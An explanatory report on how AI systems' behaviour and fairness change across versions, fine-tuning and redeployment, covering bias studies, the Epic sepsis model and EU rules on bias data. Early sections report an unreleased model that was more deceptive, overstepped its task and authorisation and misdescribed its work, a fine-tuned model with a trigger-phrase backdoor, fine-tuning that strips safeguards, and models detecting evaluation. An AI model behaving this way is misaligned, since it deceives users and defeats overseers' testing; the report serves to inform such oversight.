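Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

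xAI blamed a different change. Its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, describes an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July to code that ran before the chatbot. This accidentally brought back a set of retired instructions, which altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist antisemitic posts*. xAI said the update made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones.

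xAI noticed the unwanted replies on the morning of 8 July. That day it began to remove posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported. The faulty code was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, while people could still talk to the chatbot privately. The company later removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

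xAI's explanation doesn't settle how much the weekend's change contributed. But both changes were to instructions, and xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. If so, a test of the model alone would have missed it. A test of the whole product might have found it, provided that testers included extremist posts for Grok to answer.

### An update that OpenAI held back

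OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release, and OpenAI confirmed this to Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The decision followed concerns that researchers raised during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

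Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy but fell short in staying within its task and authorisation and in describing its work to users. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive than the previous version. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) notes that the model would also go beyond a request without checking back for directions.

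In 2025, OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts. This time, a model that had improved in one respect was not released because it had got worse in others, which is consistent with the promise to let deception block a launch. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, welcomes the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection is especially relevant to bias, because a company that chooses its own tests also decides which harms can stop a release, and the reasons Jain gave concern honesty and staying within instructions.

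### Whether newer versions are fairer

Studies that give successive versions of a model the same test have not found that each version is fairer than the last, even though developers have put more work into safety training over the years.

Cao and colleagues asked nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three from the French company Mistral to invent "20 diverse user profiles", and repeated the request until they had 10,000 people from each model. They then measured how strongly traits such as gender and ethnicity went together with occupation, education or class. Their measure, Cramér's V, is

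*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × *m*)),

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from what unrelated traits would produce, *n* is the number of profiles, and *m* is one less than the number of categories in whichever trait has fewer. *V* runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (the strongest possible link). If a model invented 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and made 60% of the men and 40% of the women engineers and everyone else a teacher, χ² would be 400 and *V* would be 0.2.

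Bias did not fall steadily across model generations, and some biases declined but returned in later releases. Some traits looked fair separately but showed strong bias in combination. The word "diverse" in the prompt may have affected the results, since it could lead a model to mix traits more than it otherwise would. Cramér's V measures only how closely two traits are linked, so a high value doesn't show which group is disadvantaged.

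*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) compared texts directed at women and at men across four model generations. The table gives the scores for women minus those for men, in standard deviations. Regard scores describe how a text portrays people, and higher toxicity scores mean more abusive language.

| Generation | Difference in regard score | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.17 | −0.06 |
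| GPT-3 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4 | −0.42 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5 | +0.33 | +0.54 |

The difference in regard changed direction twice, while the difference in toxicity moved steadily against women. But a gap measured in standard deviations can grow even as abuse declines. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a 2-point gap is 0.1 standard deviations. If a later model's scores are all low and have a standard deviation of 1 point, a half-point gap is 0.5 standard deviations. The toxicity results are therefore evidence of a growing relative difference, but they don't show that GPT-5's output was more abusive toward women than GPT-2's.

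Tests in other languages and cultures also give little reason to trust newer versions. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested eleven models for African stereotypes. Nine significantly favoured stereotypical associations, scoring 0.63 to 0.78, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Llama 3.2 3B, from September 2024, had the highest score, while the much older GPT-2 Large scored 0.69. None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the largest models.

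*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether seven models, including large commercial ones, linked Straattaal, a variety of Dutch common among young people of many backgrounds, with names that suggest a migration background. All seven did. The link was weakest in Qwen3-30B and strongest in newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. Part of the link may reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal. It would cause harm if a model used it against someone, for instance by giving a job application a lower mark because it contained Straattaal words.

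Newer versions of image generators can also be more biased. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found more gender bias in Stable Diffusion XL than in the earlier version 1.5 and advises users to test each version.

These studies show that a firm can't rely on a higher version number as evidence of fairness. It is unclear from them whether newer models are generally more biased, because they used different measures and some found improvements between particular versions.

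Switching suppliers carries a similar risk. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models in several languages and measured how much their responses changed with a person's apparent religion, gender or race. The average change was 8.1 times as large in the most biased model as in the least biased. Only Llama 4 Maverick's responses changed little for all three characteristics, so a firm that chose by overall score could pick a model that was worse for the group it serves.

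### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

A firm can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the firm's own task. This can undo some of the supplier's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards, but less. After training on one such dataset, the model gave harmful answers to over 30% of the harmful test requests, up from under 6%.

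Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself. Another version of the model was trained to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It gave hostile answers only when that phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have missed them.

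Neither study measured whether fine-tuning made models treat groups unequally, and few firms would train a model on deliberately insecure code. But the result with ordinary data should concern any firm that relies on the supplier's safety tests, because the supplier tested the model before the firm changed it.

### What firms that build on a model can do

A firm's first protection is to pin a version, which means setting its software to request one dated release instead of whichever is current. For example, Cao and colleagues tested mistral-medium-2505, whose name identifies a release from May 2025. Pinning gives the firm time to compare versions before it switches. But it usually fixes only the weights, so the supplier may still change filters, tools or other software around them. Pinning would not have protected against a fault like Grok's, which arose in code outside the model. A pinned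 model also misses later improvements and can become less suitable as the firm's users change.

Before switching, the firm should run its own tests on both versions, whether or not the law requires a new assessment. A recruiter could take 200 real CVs, make four copies of each with names typical of different groups, and ask both versions to score every copy using five phrasings of the request, which would produce 8,000 scores. The same CV should get the same score under any name, so the recruiter doesn't have to wait for outcomes, whereas a hospital measuring its true-positive rate does. The recruiter should examine each group and phrasing separately, and count negative flips as well as comparing averages.

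Such a test detects only reactions to names, so it would not show, for example, that a new version misunderstands CVs written by people who learned the language as adults. Rao and colleagues also note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use.

The firm can also ask its supplier for notice of changes. A useful contract would require notice of changes to the system prompt, filters and tools as well as the weights, and would require the supplier to keep the old version available while customers test the new one. A small customer may have too little bargaining power to get these terms. Notice also helps only if the supplier understands what it has changed. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so any advance notice would probably have included little about sycophancy.

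None of these measures lets a firm keep a version forever, because suppliers retire old models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they complained. Business customers who use a model through a programming interface usually get more warning. If a firm has three months' notice and needs six weeks to test the replacement, it has about six weeks left to fix any problem or find another supplier. A firm that has fine-tuned the old model must also fine-tune the new one and test its safeguards again. A firm can avoid forced retirement by running its own copy of a model with public weights, but it must then maintain the safety filters and correct faults itself.

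## Moving a system to new people, places or purposes

A firm that runs its own copy of a model can keep it unchanged for years. But if the firm uses the model on different people, in a different place or for a different purpose, some of the old test results stop applying. Which results still apply depends on which of these has changed.

### What earlier tests still show

A system's test results carry over best to new people when only the proportions of the groups change. Suppose a clinic has more older patients than the hospital that tested a system, but patients of each age resemble the hospital's patients of that age. The true- and false-positive rates for each age group should then still hold. They may not hold if the people within a group differ, and a group that nobody tested has no measured rates. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) warns,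 for example, that a tool tested on adult outpatients may misclassify children's lesions. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) discusses imported X-ray tools for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis in former miners in southern Africa. When patients, diseases or imaging methods differ from those in the training data, accuracy falls, and marginalised groups usually suffer most.

When a system moves to a new setting, the people may be similar, but the scanners, laboratory tests, record codes or staff routines differ. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019) cites a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays that used the same cut-off on five datasets. On one it raised no false alarms, and on another it wrongly flagged 43% of the normal X-rays. Such a system may still rank patients well, so its earlier results are a reason to try it, but the cut-off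 needs to be tested again in the new setting.

A system's effects also depend on the staff who use it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses tools that advise judges on whether to release defendants before trial. A tool's maker may promise that racial disparity will stay below some limit, but that depends on what judges do with the advice. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30% of each of two groups. If a judge overrules half of those recommendations for one group but otherwise follows the tool, 15% of that group and 30% of the other will be detained.

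When a system is used for a new purpose, its measured error rates may still be correct but no longer acceptable. In CV screening, a false negative ends a candidate's chances, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview. In a court, a false positive is the more serious error. If the new purpose also requires a different prediction, the old results are very weak evidence of how well the system will work. For example, hospitals used accurate forecasts of cost to find the patients who most needed care, but accuracy on cost did not show that the forecasts could identify need. A new purpose can also shift legal duties to the organisation that chose it.

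### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues use the term "portability trap" for the mistake of assuming that a design that is fair in one social setting will be fair in another. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this habit by treating reoffending, loan default and poor job performance as the same kind of prediction problem. But fairness is a property of the whole court or workplace, and the software is only one part of that. To make the whole fair, a designer has to build in assumptions about how staff respond, which errors matter most and how far the records can be trusted. A system that fits one institution closely is therefore less portable, whether it is moved from a court to an employer or from one court to another.

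Statisticians have methods for adapting a model to a new setting, but Selbst and colleagues argue that these methods treat the setting only as a change in how often particular features and outcomes occur together in the data. Two courts could have identical data, yet a flag might lead to a reminder message in one and to detention in the other.

This is a good argument for requiring new evidence after a system is moved, but only tests at new sites can show how often fairness is lost.

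### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis.

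The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It also identified just 183 sepsis patients (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time, the people an alert could have helped most.

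Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers agreed Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and the researchers considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically useful. The low AUC therefore partly reflects a disagreement about what the model should predict.

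The model also relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when it used data from before doctors became suspicious, and 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. A model like this depends on how quickly local doctors act. In other tests, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

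Epic released a second version in 2022. Each hospital can train this version on its own records, whereas the first used the same fixed formula everywhere (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. They set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

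| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that involved sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local training, because no site used the new version without it. Even after local training, the right cut-off varied widely between sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

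These figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis before the model could produce a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared AUCs and typical scores, and groups with equal AUCs can have different true-positive rates at the same cut-off.

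In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Why fairness can fail to transfer

The sepsis studies mostly concern accuracy. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a fairness measure will keep its value at a new site. The gap between groups in the rate of positive decisions stays the same if the model's inputs have the same distribution within each group at both sites. The gap in error rates stays the same if, within each group, the inputs have the same distribution at both sites for people who have the outcome and for people who do not. If neither condition holds, either gap may grow, shrink or change direction.

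Neither condition held for a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the US cases and 12.86 on the Colombian ones. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common than among US patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed.

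The researchers' second example was a move within one Boston hospital. They trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but it affected different groups. The model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 in general intensive care and more accurate in the cardiac units. A standard fairness correction reduced the gap to 0.8 points in general intensive care, but the corrected model had a gap of 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

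A correction that closes a gap at one hospital can widen a gap at another. Suppose a model's true-positive rate at the first hospital is 6 percentage points lower for older patients than for younger ones, so the developer lowers the cut-off for older patients until the rates match. At the second hospital, the rate for older patients is already 4 points higher without the correction. If the lower cut-off has the same effect there, the gap grows to 10 points.

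Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested transfer on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere. Fairness transferred well for some of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined. For age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. But in five combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was only weakly positive.

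A separate model, trained in California to recognise healthy X-rays, had almost the same false-positive rate for men and women there. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than in California. This left women's rate 3.2 points above men's, so the model missed illness more often in women.

Yang and colleagues found that when only data from the original site were available, choosing the model with the smallest gap there was not the best strategy. Models whose internal features revealed less about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps at new sites on average. Choosing models this way is useful, but it does not replace a local test, and it could do harm where sex or age affects the disease.

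More recent evidence from outside medicine supports the same conclusion. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, trained models on Californian census data to predict people's incomes and tested them in 11 other states. One standard method was set to allow a gap of 1 percentage point between racial groups in the rate of positive predictions. In the other states, the gap between White people and everyone else averaged 7.9 points.

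### Planning for a different mix of people

Taturyan and colleagues also propose a method that prepares a model for such moves. It assumes that only the groups' shares of the population change, while the people within each group stay the same. If a model gives positive decisions to a share *r*₀ of one group and *r*₁ of another, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, then

overall positive rate = *r*₀ + π(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

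If two groups have rates of 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share grows from 0% to 100%. If the groups have equal rates, the mix doesn't affect the overall rate. Statistical parity is therefore equivalent to the overall rate staying stable when only the mix of groups changes.

The method trains 30 simple models, each on data reweighted to represent a different mix of groups. It then looks for the most accurate weighted average of their predictions whose overall positive rate stays close to a chosen target across many simulated mixes. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the result stays within a calculable distance of the target for every mix in the chosen range. If sampling error is ignored, that distance is at most

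tolerance × (*s* + *d*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the simulated shares and *d* is how far the new population's share is from their average. With a tolerance of 1 point and shares between 5% and 95%, this is at most 0.7 points. The table shows the results of the California experiment for statistical parity.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average gap between groups (points) | Largest distance from target rate (points) |
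|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Parity rule during training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Correction after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| New method | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty, an earlier method for changing populations | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

The new method stayed closest to the target without losing accuracy, while Shifty nearly eliminated the gap between groups but was much less accurate. The result was 1.5 points rather than 0.7, which is consistent with states differing in more than their racial mix. On another income dataset, the new method lost more accuracy than its rivals when the parity limit was strict, partly because it can always steady the overall rate by relying more on models that give everyone the same answer.

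The guarantee is narrow. Under the assumed change, the gap between the groups can't change even without the method, so the method adds only control over the overall rate. A hospital may not want that rate to stay fixed, since it should flag more people where more people are ill. A version of the method for true-positive rates avoids this problem. The guarantee doesn't cover the changes that Schrouff and colleagues found in the diseases and images within each group. The method could help a lender that expands into a region with a different mix of otherwise similar applicants, but the lender would first have to check that they are similar.

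### A check before redeployment

The organisation should repeat the impact assessment for the system's new role before taking any measurements, because further tests are pointless if what the system predicts doesn't match its new purpose.

The team should next compare the populations, and Schrouff and colleagues offer a step-by-step method. The team first compares age and sex, then reweights the records so that these match and compares how common each outcome is. It then matches the outcomes as well and compares the inputs. This shows which parts of the data have changed, and so which of the old results are in doubt. A small sample may miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't rule out a problem. The team should also compare equipment, record codes and staff routines.

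The team then needs to test the system on local cases with known outcomes, ideally in a silent run. It has to agree on how to define the outcome before the test starts, or it may end up arguing about the definition afterwards, as Epic and the Michigan researchers did.

Recalibration comes next. If only the base rate has changed, and people with and without the outcome otherwise look the same at both sites, the team can correct each predicted risk with a formula:

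new odds = old odds × (base-rate odds at the new site / base-rate odds at the old site),

where the odds are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. A risk of 20% at a hospital where 7.1% of patients develop sepsis becomes 6.9% at one where 2.2% do. If more than the base rate has changed, the team has to fit the correction to local outcomes. It also has to choose a new cut-off. None of this will rescue a model that ranks local patients badly, which needs retraining or replacement.

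The team should test the system by group after recalibrating it, because a new cut-off changes every group's error rates. The test needs cases that the team did not use to recalibrate. The team also needs to retest any fairness correction from the old site, since it may widen the gap at the new one, as it did in the cardiac units.

The organisation should refuse the move for the same reasons that would stop a first release, such as a gap above the preset limit. Refusing leaves the current process in place, and that process may be biased or miss many cases, so the team should measure it too.

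### When local data are too few

Many organisations will have too few cases for the test by group. Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest gap that a test could detect for a group of a given size. For small groups, Ferrara also recommends Bayesian methods, which express the remaining uncertainty directly. Suppose the true-positive rate is about 74%, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

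| Real cases in each group | Smallest gap the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 25 points |
| 200 | About 12 points |
| 1,000 | About 5 points |

If 2.2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs data on about 9,000 patients in a group to find 200 cases. A hospital with 50 cases per group can rule out a disastrous gap between groups but could still miss a serious one, and it should say so in its report.

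Organisations can pool results, for example after a small pilot, without sharing records. In the 2026 sepsis study, each health system analysed its own data and shared only the results. Combined results can show whether a model tends to work worse for one group, but each hospital still needs its own cut-off, since the right one ranged from 14 to 37. Until there is enough evidence, the organisation can limit the system to groups it has been shown to work for, or have staff assess everyone else without it. The second option is fair only if those people receive equally good attention.

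### The dispute over local validation

Supporters of local validation want every institution to test a system on its own population before using it. The sepsis results are their best evidence, because a hospital that trusted the developer's figures could have missed most of its cases without knowing it. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the first version did not reach a useful true-positive rate in two county emergency departments, and they also see a need for testing at each hospital. Institutions may not be able to rely on regulators for this, since Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the maker's own assessment. Patients and job applicants depend on local tests because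 they usually don't know which system assessed them.

The case against a universal requirement is that small institutions can't meet it. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3% sees 90 cases a year, or 18 from group B if that group accounts for a fifth of them. Detecting the 9-point gap in the earlier hospital example took about 270 cases from group B, which this hospital would need 15 years to collect. An employer that hires ten people a year has the same problem. Testing also takes staff who can label cases and analyse the results. A strict rule could therefore restrict useful systems to large hospitals and leave patients elsewhere with worse care.

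This objection is a good reason not to require every institution to run every test alone, but it doesn't justify using a system without local evidence. With its 90 cases, the small hospital could estimate a true-positive rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points, so it could discover within a year that a borrowed cut-off was badly wrong. It could also compare its patients with those in the developer's tests without any outcome data. Fifteen similar hospitals could together collect the 270 cases in a year, and a company that sells hiring software could likewise pool data from its customers.

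The seller should pay for most of this shared testing because it can spread the cost over all its customers. If the seller will not provide results from comparable sites and the institution has too few cases to produce its own, the institution should not let the system decide who receives care or a job.

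## Detecting growing disparities in a live system

A system that passes a local test can still get worse for one group after a few months of use. To notice this, an organisation has to keep measuring the gaps between groups while the system runs. It needs to know what happened to people, which groups they belong to, and enough cases from each group to tell a real change from chance. Live systems often lack all three, and statistical alarms can't make up for the missing data.

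### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how much a delay in learning true outcomes affects the detection of a system's decline. The study simulated a mental-health classifier that scored 300 people a day and whose precision slowly fell from 78% to below 70%. An alarm that compared predictions with true outcomes went off soon after the decline began if the outcomes were available at once. When they took months or years, as they often do in mental health, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended. Alarms that tracked only the system's inputs did not solve this problem. They compared 22 features at each step, and some always varied by chance, so alerts appeared even before anything had changed and were unrelated to the actual drift.

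Delay can also distort early results. The COMPAS tool predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years. If a flagged person reoffends after three months, the flag counts as correct at once, but it counts as a false positive only after two years without an offence. The early results on flagged people therefore consist entirely of correct flags. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, in date order, as if a monitor had been running at the time. For two years the monitor could not assess false positives. It then took less than a month to establish that the false positive rates for African-American and European-American defendants differed. The paper treats the two-year wait as a minor problem because such tools stay in use for a long time. That seems to understate the harm, since courts would have received two years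 of scores before anyone could prove the disparity.

Disparities can be hidden when some of the cases a system misses are never recorded. Suppose the hospital's system finds 74 of 100 real cases in group A and 65 of 100 in group B. Half of the missed patients in group A come back with worse symptoms and get a diagnosis, but only a fifth of those in group B do, perhaps because they find it harder to see a doctor. According to the hospital's records, the system then found 74 of 87 known cases in group A (85%) and 65 of 72 in group B (90%), so it appears to work better for group B even though it missed more of that group's cases. To avoid this error, the hospital has to keep examining a random sample of people the system did not flag, as it did during silent running.

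While an organisation waits for outcomes, it can track figures that don't depend on them, such as how often the system flags each group and how often staff overrule it. A lender can also use an early sign of trouble, such as a missed first payment. Ferrara offers a more elaborate check, which trains a second model to guess each person's group from how much each feature contributed to the first model's decision about them. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, the first model reaches its decisions differently for the two groups, even if it approves both at the same rate. But the groups may also differ in ways that matter to the decision, so this result is only a reason to investigate further.

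### Finding out who belongs to which group

All these checks require data on group membership, which many organisations don't record. US law, for example, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race unless the loan is a mortgage. A common workaround is to use a proxy, an estimate of a person's group based on other information. US lenders and regulators often estimate race from surname and neighbourhood using census figures.

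Random mistakes in a proxy make a gap look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 80% of group A and 70% of group B, the groups are equally large, and the proxy labels 80% of each group correctly. People labelled A then have an approval rate of

0.80 × 80% + 0.20 × 70% = 78%,

while people labelled B have a rate of 72%. The bank measures a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

Other mistakes make a gap look larger. Suppose half of group B live in poor, segregated neighbourhoods, where the bank approves 60% of them. The other half live elsewhere, and the bank approves 80% of them, the same as in group A. The true gap is again 10 points, but a proxy based on neighbourhood will count only the first half as members of B and show a gap of 20. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), by Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues, found this pattern in mortgage applications. When the researchers used location to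 assign each applicant to one race, they generally overestimated the gap, by an amount that varied greatly with the probability they required before assigning a race. When they instead counted each applicant partly towards each group, according to the estimated probabilities, they tended to underestimate the gap. An organisation that relies on a proxy should therefore report the results of both methods.

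Asking people directly which group they belong to is more accurate, but not everyone answers. If 70% of group A and 50% of group B get a loan, and 60% of successful applicants but only 30% of refused ones return the survey, the approval rates among those who answer will be 82% and 67%. The measured gap will be about 16 points instead of 20. The bank can reduce this error by asking before it announces the decision, and by keeping the answers away from the staff who decide.

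People may be more willing to tell a trusted third party, such as a university or statistics office, which groups they belong to. The company sends coded decisions to the third party, which matches them to its own data on groups and returns only the rates. Airbnb set up a version of this in 2020 for Project Lighthouse, where an outside contractor recorded guests' perceived race, judging by their names and photographs. Perceived race is the right measure if hosts discriminate on appearance, but it may differ from how guests describe themselves. Matching also fails for some people, often those who have moved or changed their names, so the rates leave them out.

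Tests with matched inputs, such as copies of one CV under different names, don't require data on anyone's real group. But a name can also suggest age or social class, so testers should use many names for each group. These tests can't show whether a system makes more mistakes on one group's real applications, because the invented applicants have no real outcomes to check its decisions against.

### What Article 4a of the EU AI Act permits

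In Europe, fear of breaking the law has been another obstacle. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. The exception did not cover deployers, such as hospitals or employers, which use a system under their own authority.

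The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may process special categories of data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article mentions feedback loops as a particular concern. All of the following conditions must hold:

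- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use of the data, and the organisation protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and a duty of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
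- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies advised keeping the requirement that it be strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that legislators restored the stricter test.

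Several of these conditions fit a single audit better than continuous monitoring. A hospital that deletes its patients' ethnic data after correcting a bias must collect new data, and justify doing so again, to check next year whether the bias has returned. It can still keep each month's rates and counts, which are enough for most of the alarms described below. The ban on access by other parties makes it hard to send sensitive data to an outside auditor. A third party that collects data on groups itself and receives only coded decisions may avoid this problem, but it needs its own legal basis, such as consent. The condition about other data means that an organisation should try matched inputs first if they could answer its question. Matched inputs can't measure error rates on real people, so there is a good case that using sensitive data for that purpose is strictly necessary.

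For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a removes a legal obstacle to looking for bias but explicitly does not require anyone to look. An organisation can still avoid learning about its disparities by not collecting the data.

### How few cases limit what a monitor can detect

Suppose the hospital has solved these problems. In one period it records 200 real cases in group B and 2,000 in group A, and the system finds about 80% of the cases in each. The 95% margin of error on the gap between the two true-positive rates is

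1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000) = 5.8 percentage points.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from group B, the smaller group. Even with unlimited cases from group A, the margin would still be 5.5 points. To reduce it to 2 points with the same mix of patients, the hospital would need about 1,700 cases from group B and 17,000 from group A.

Very small groups can distort a summary measure of disparity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, measured the largest gap in error rates between any two racial groups in COMPAS test data and found a gap of 100 percentage points for one model. The test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 29.6 points. This makes the figure usable but leaves the people in those groups unmonitored, so someone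 should review their cases individually.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) recommends printing the smallest detectable gap beside every result. For this hospital, that gap would be about 8 points.

### Checking each time window

The simplest alarm divides time into windows and tests each one separately, as SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), does. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, a customer allows the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions to range from −10 to +10 percentage points, and the tool recalculates the gap from each two-day window of data.

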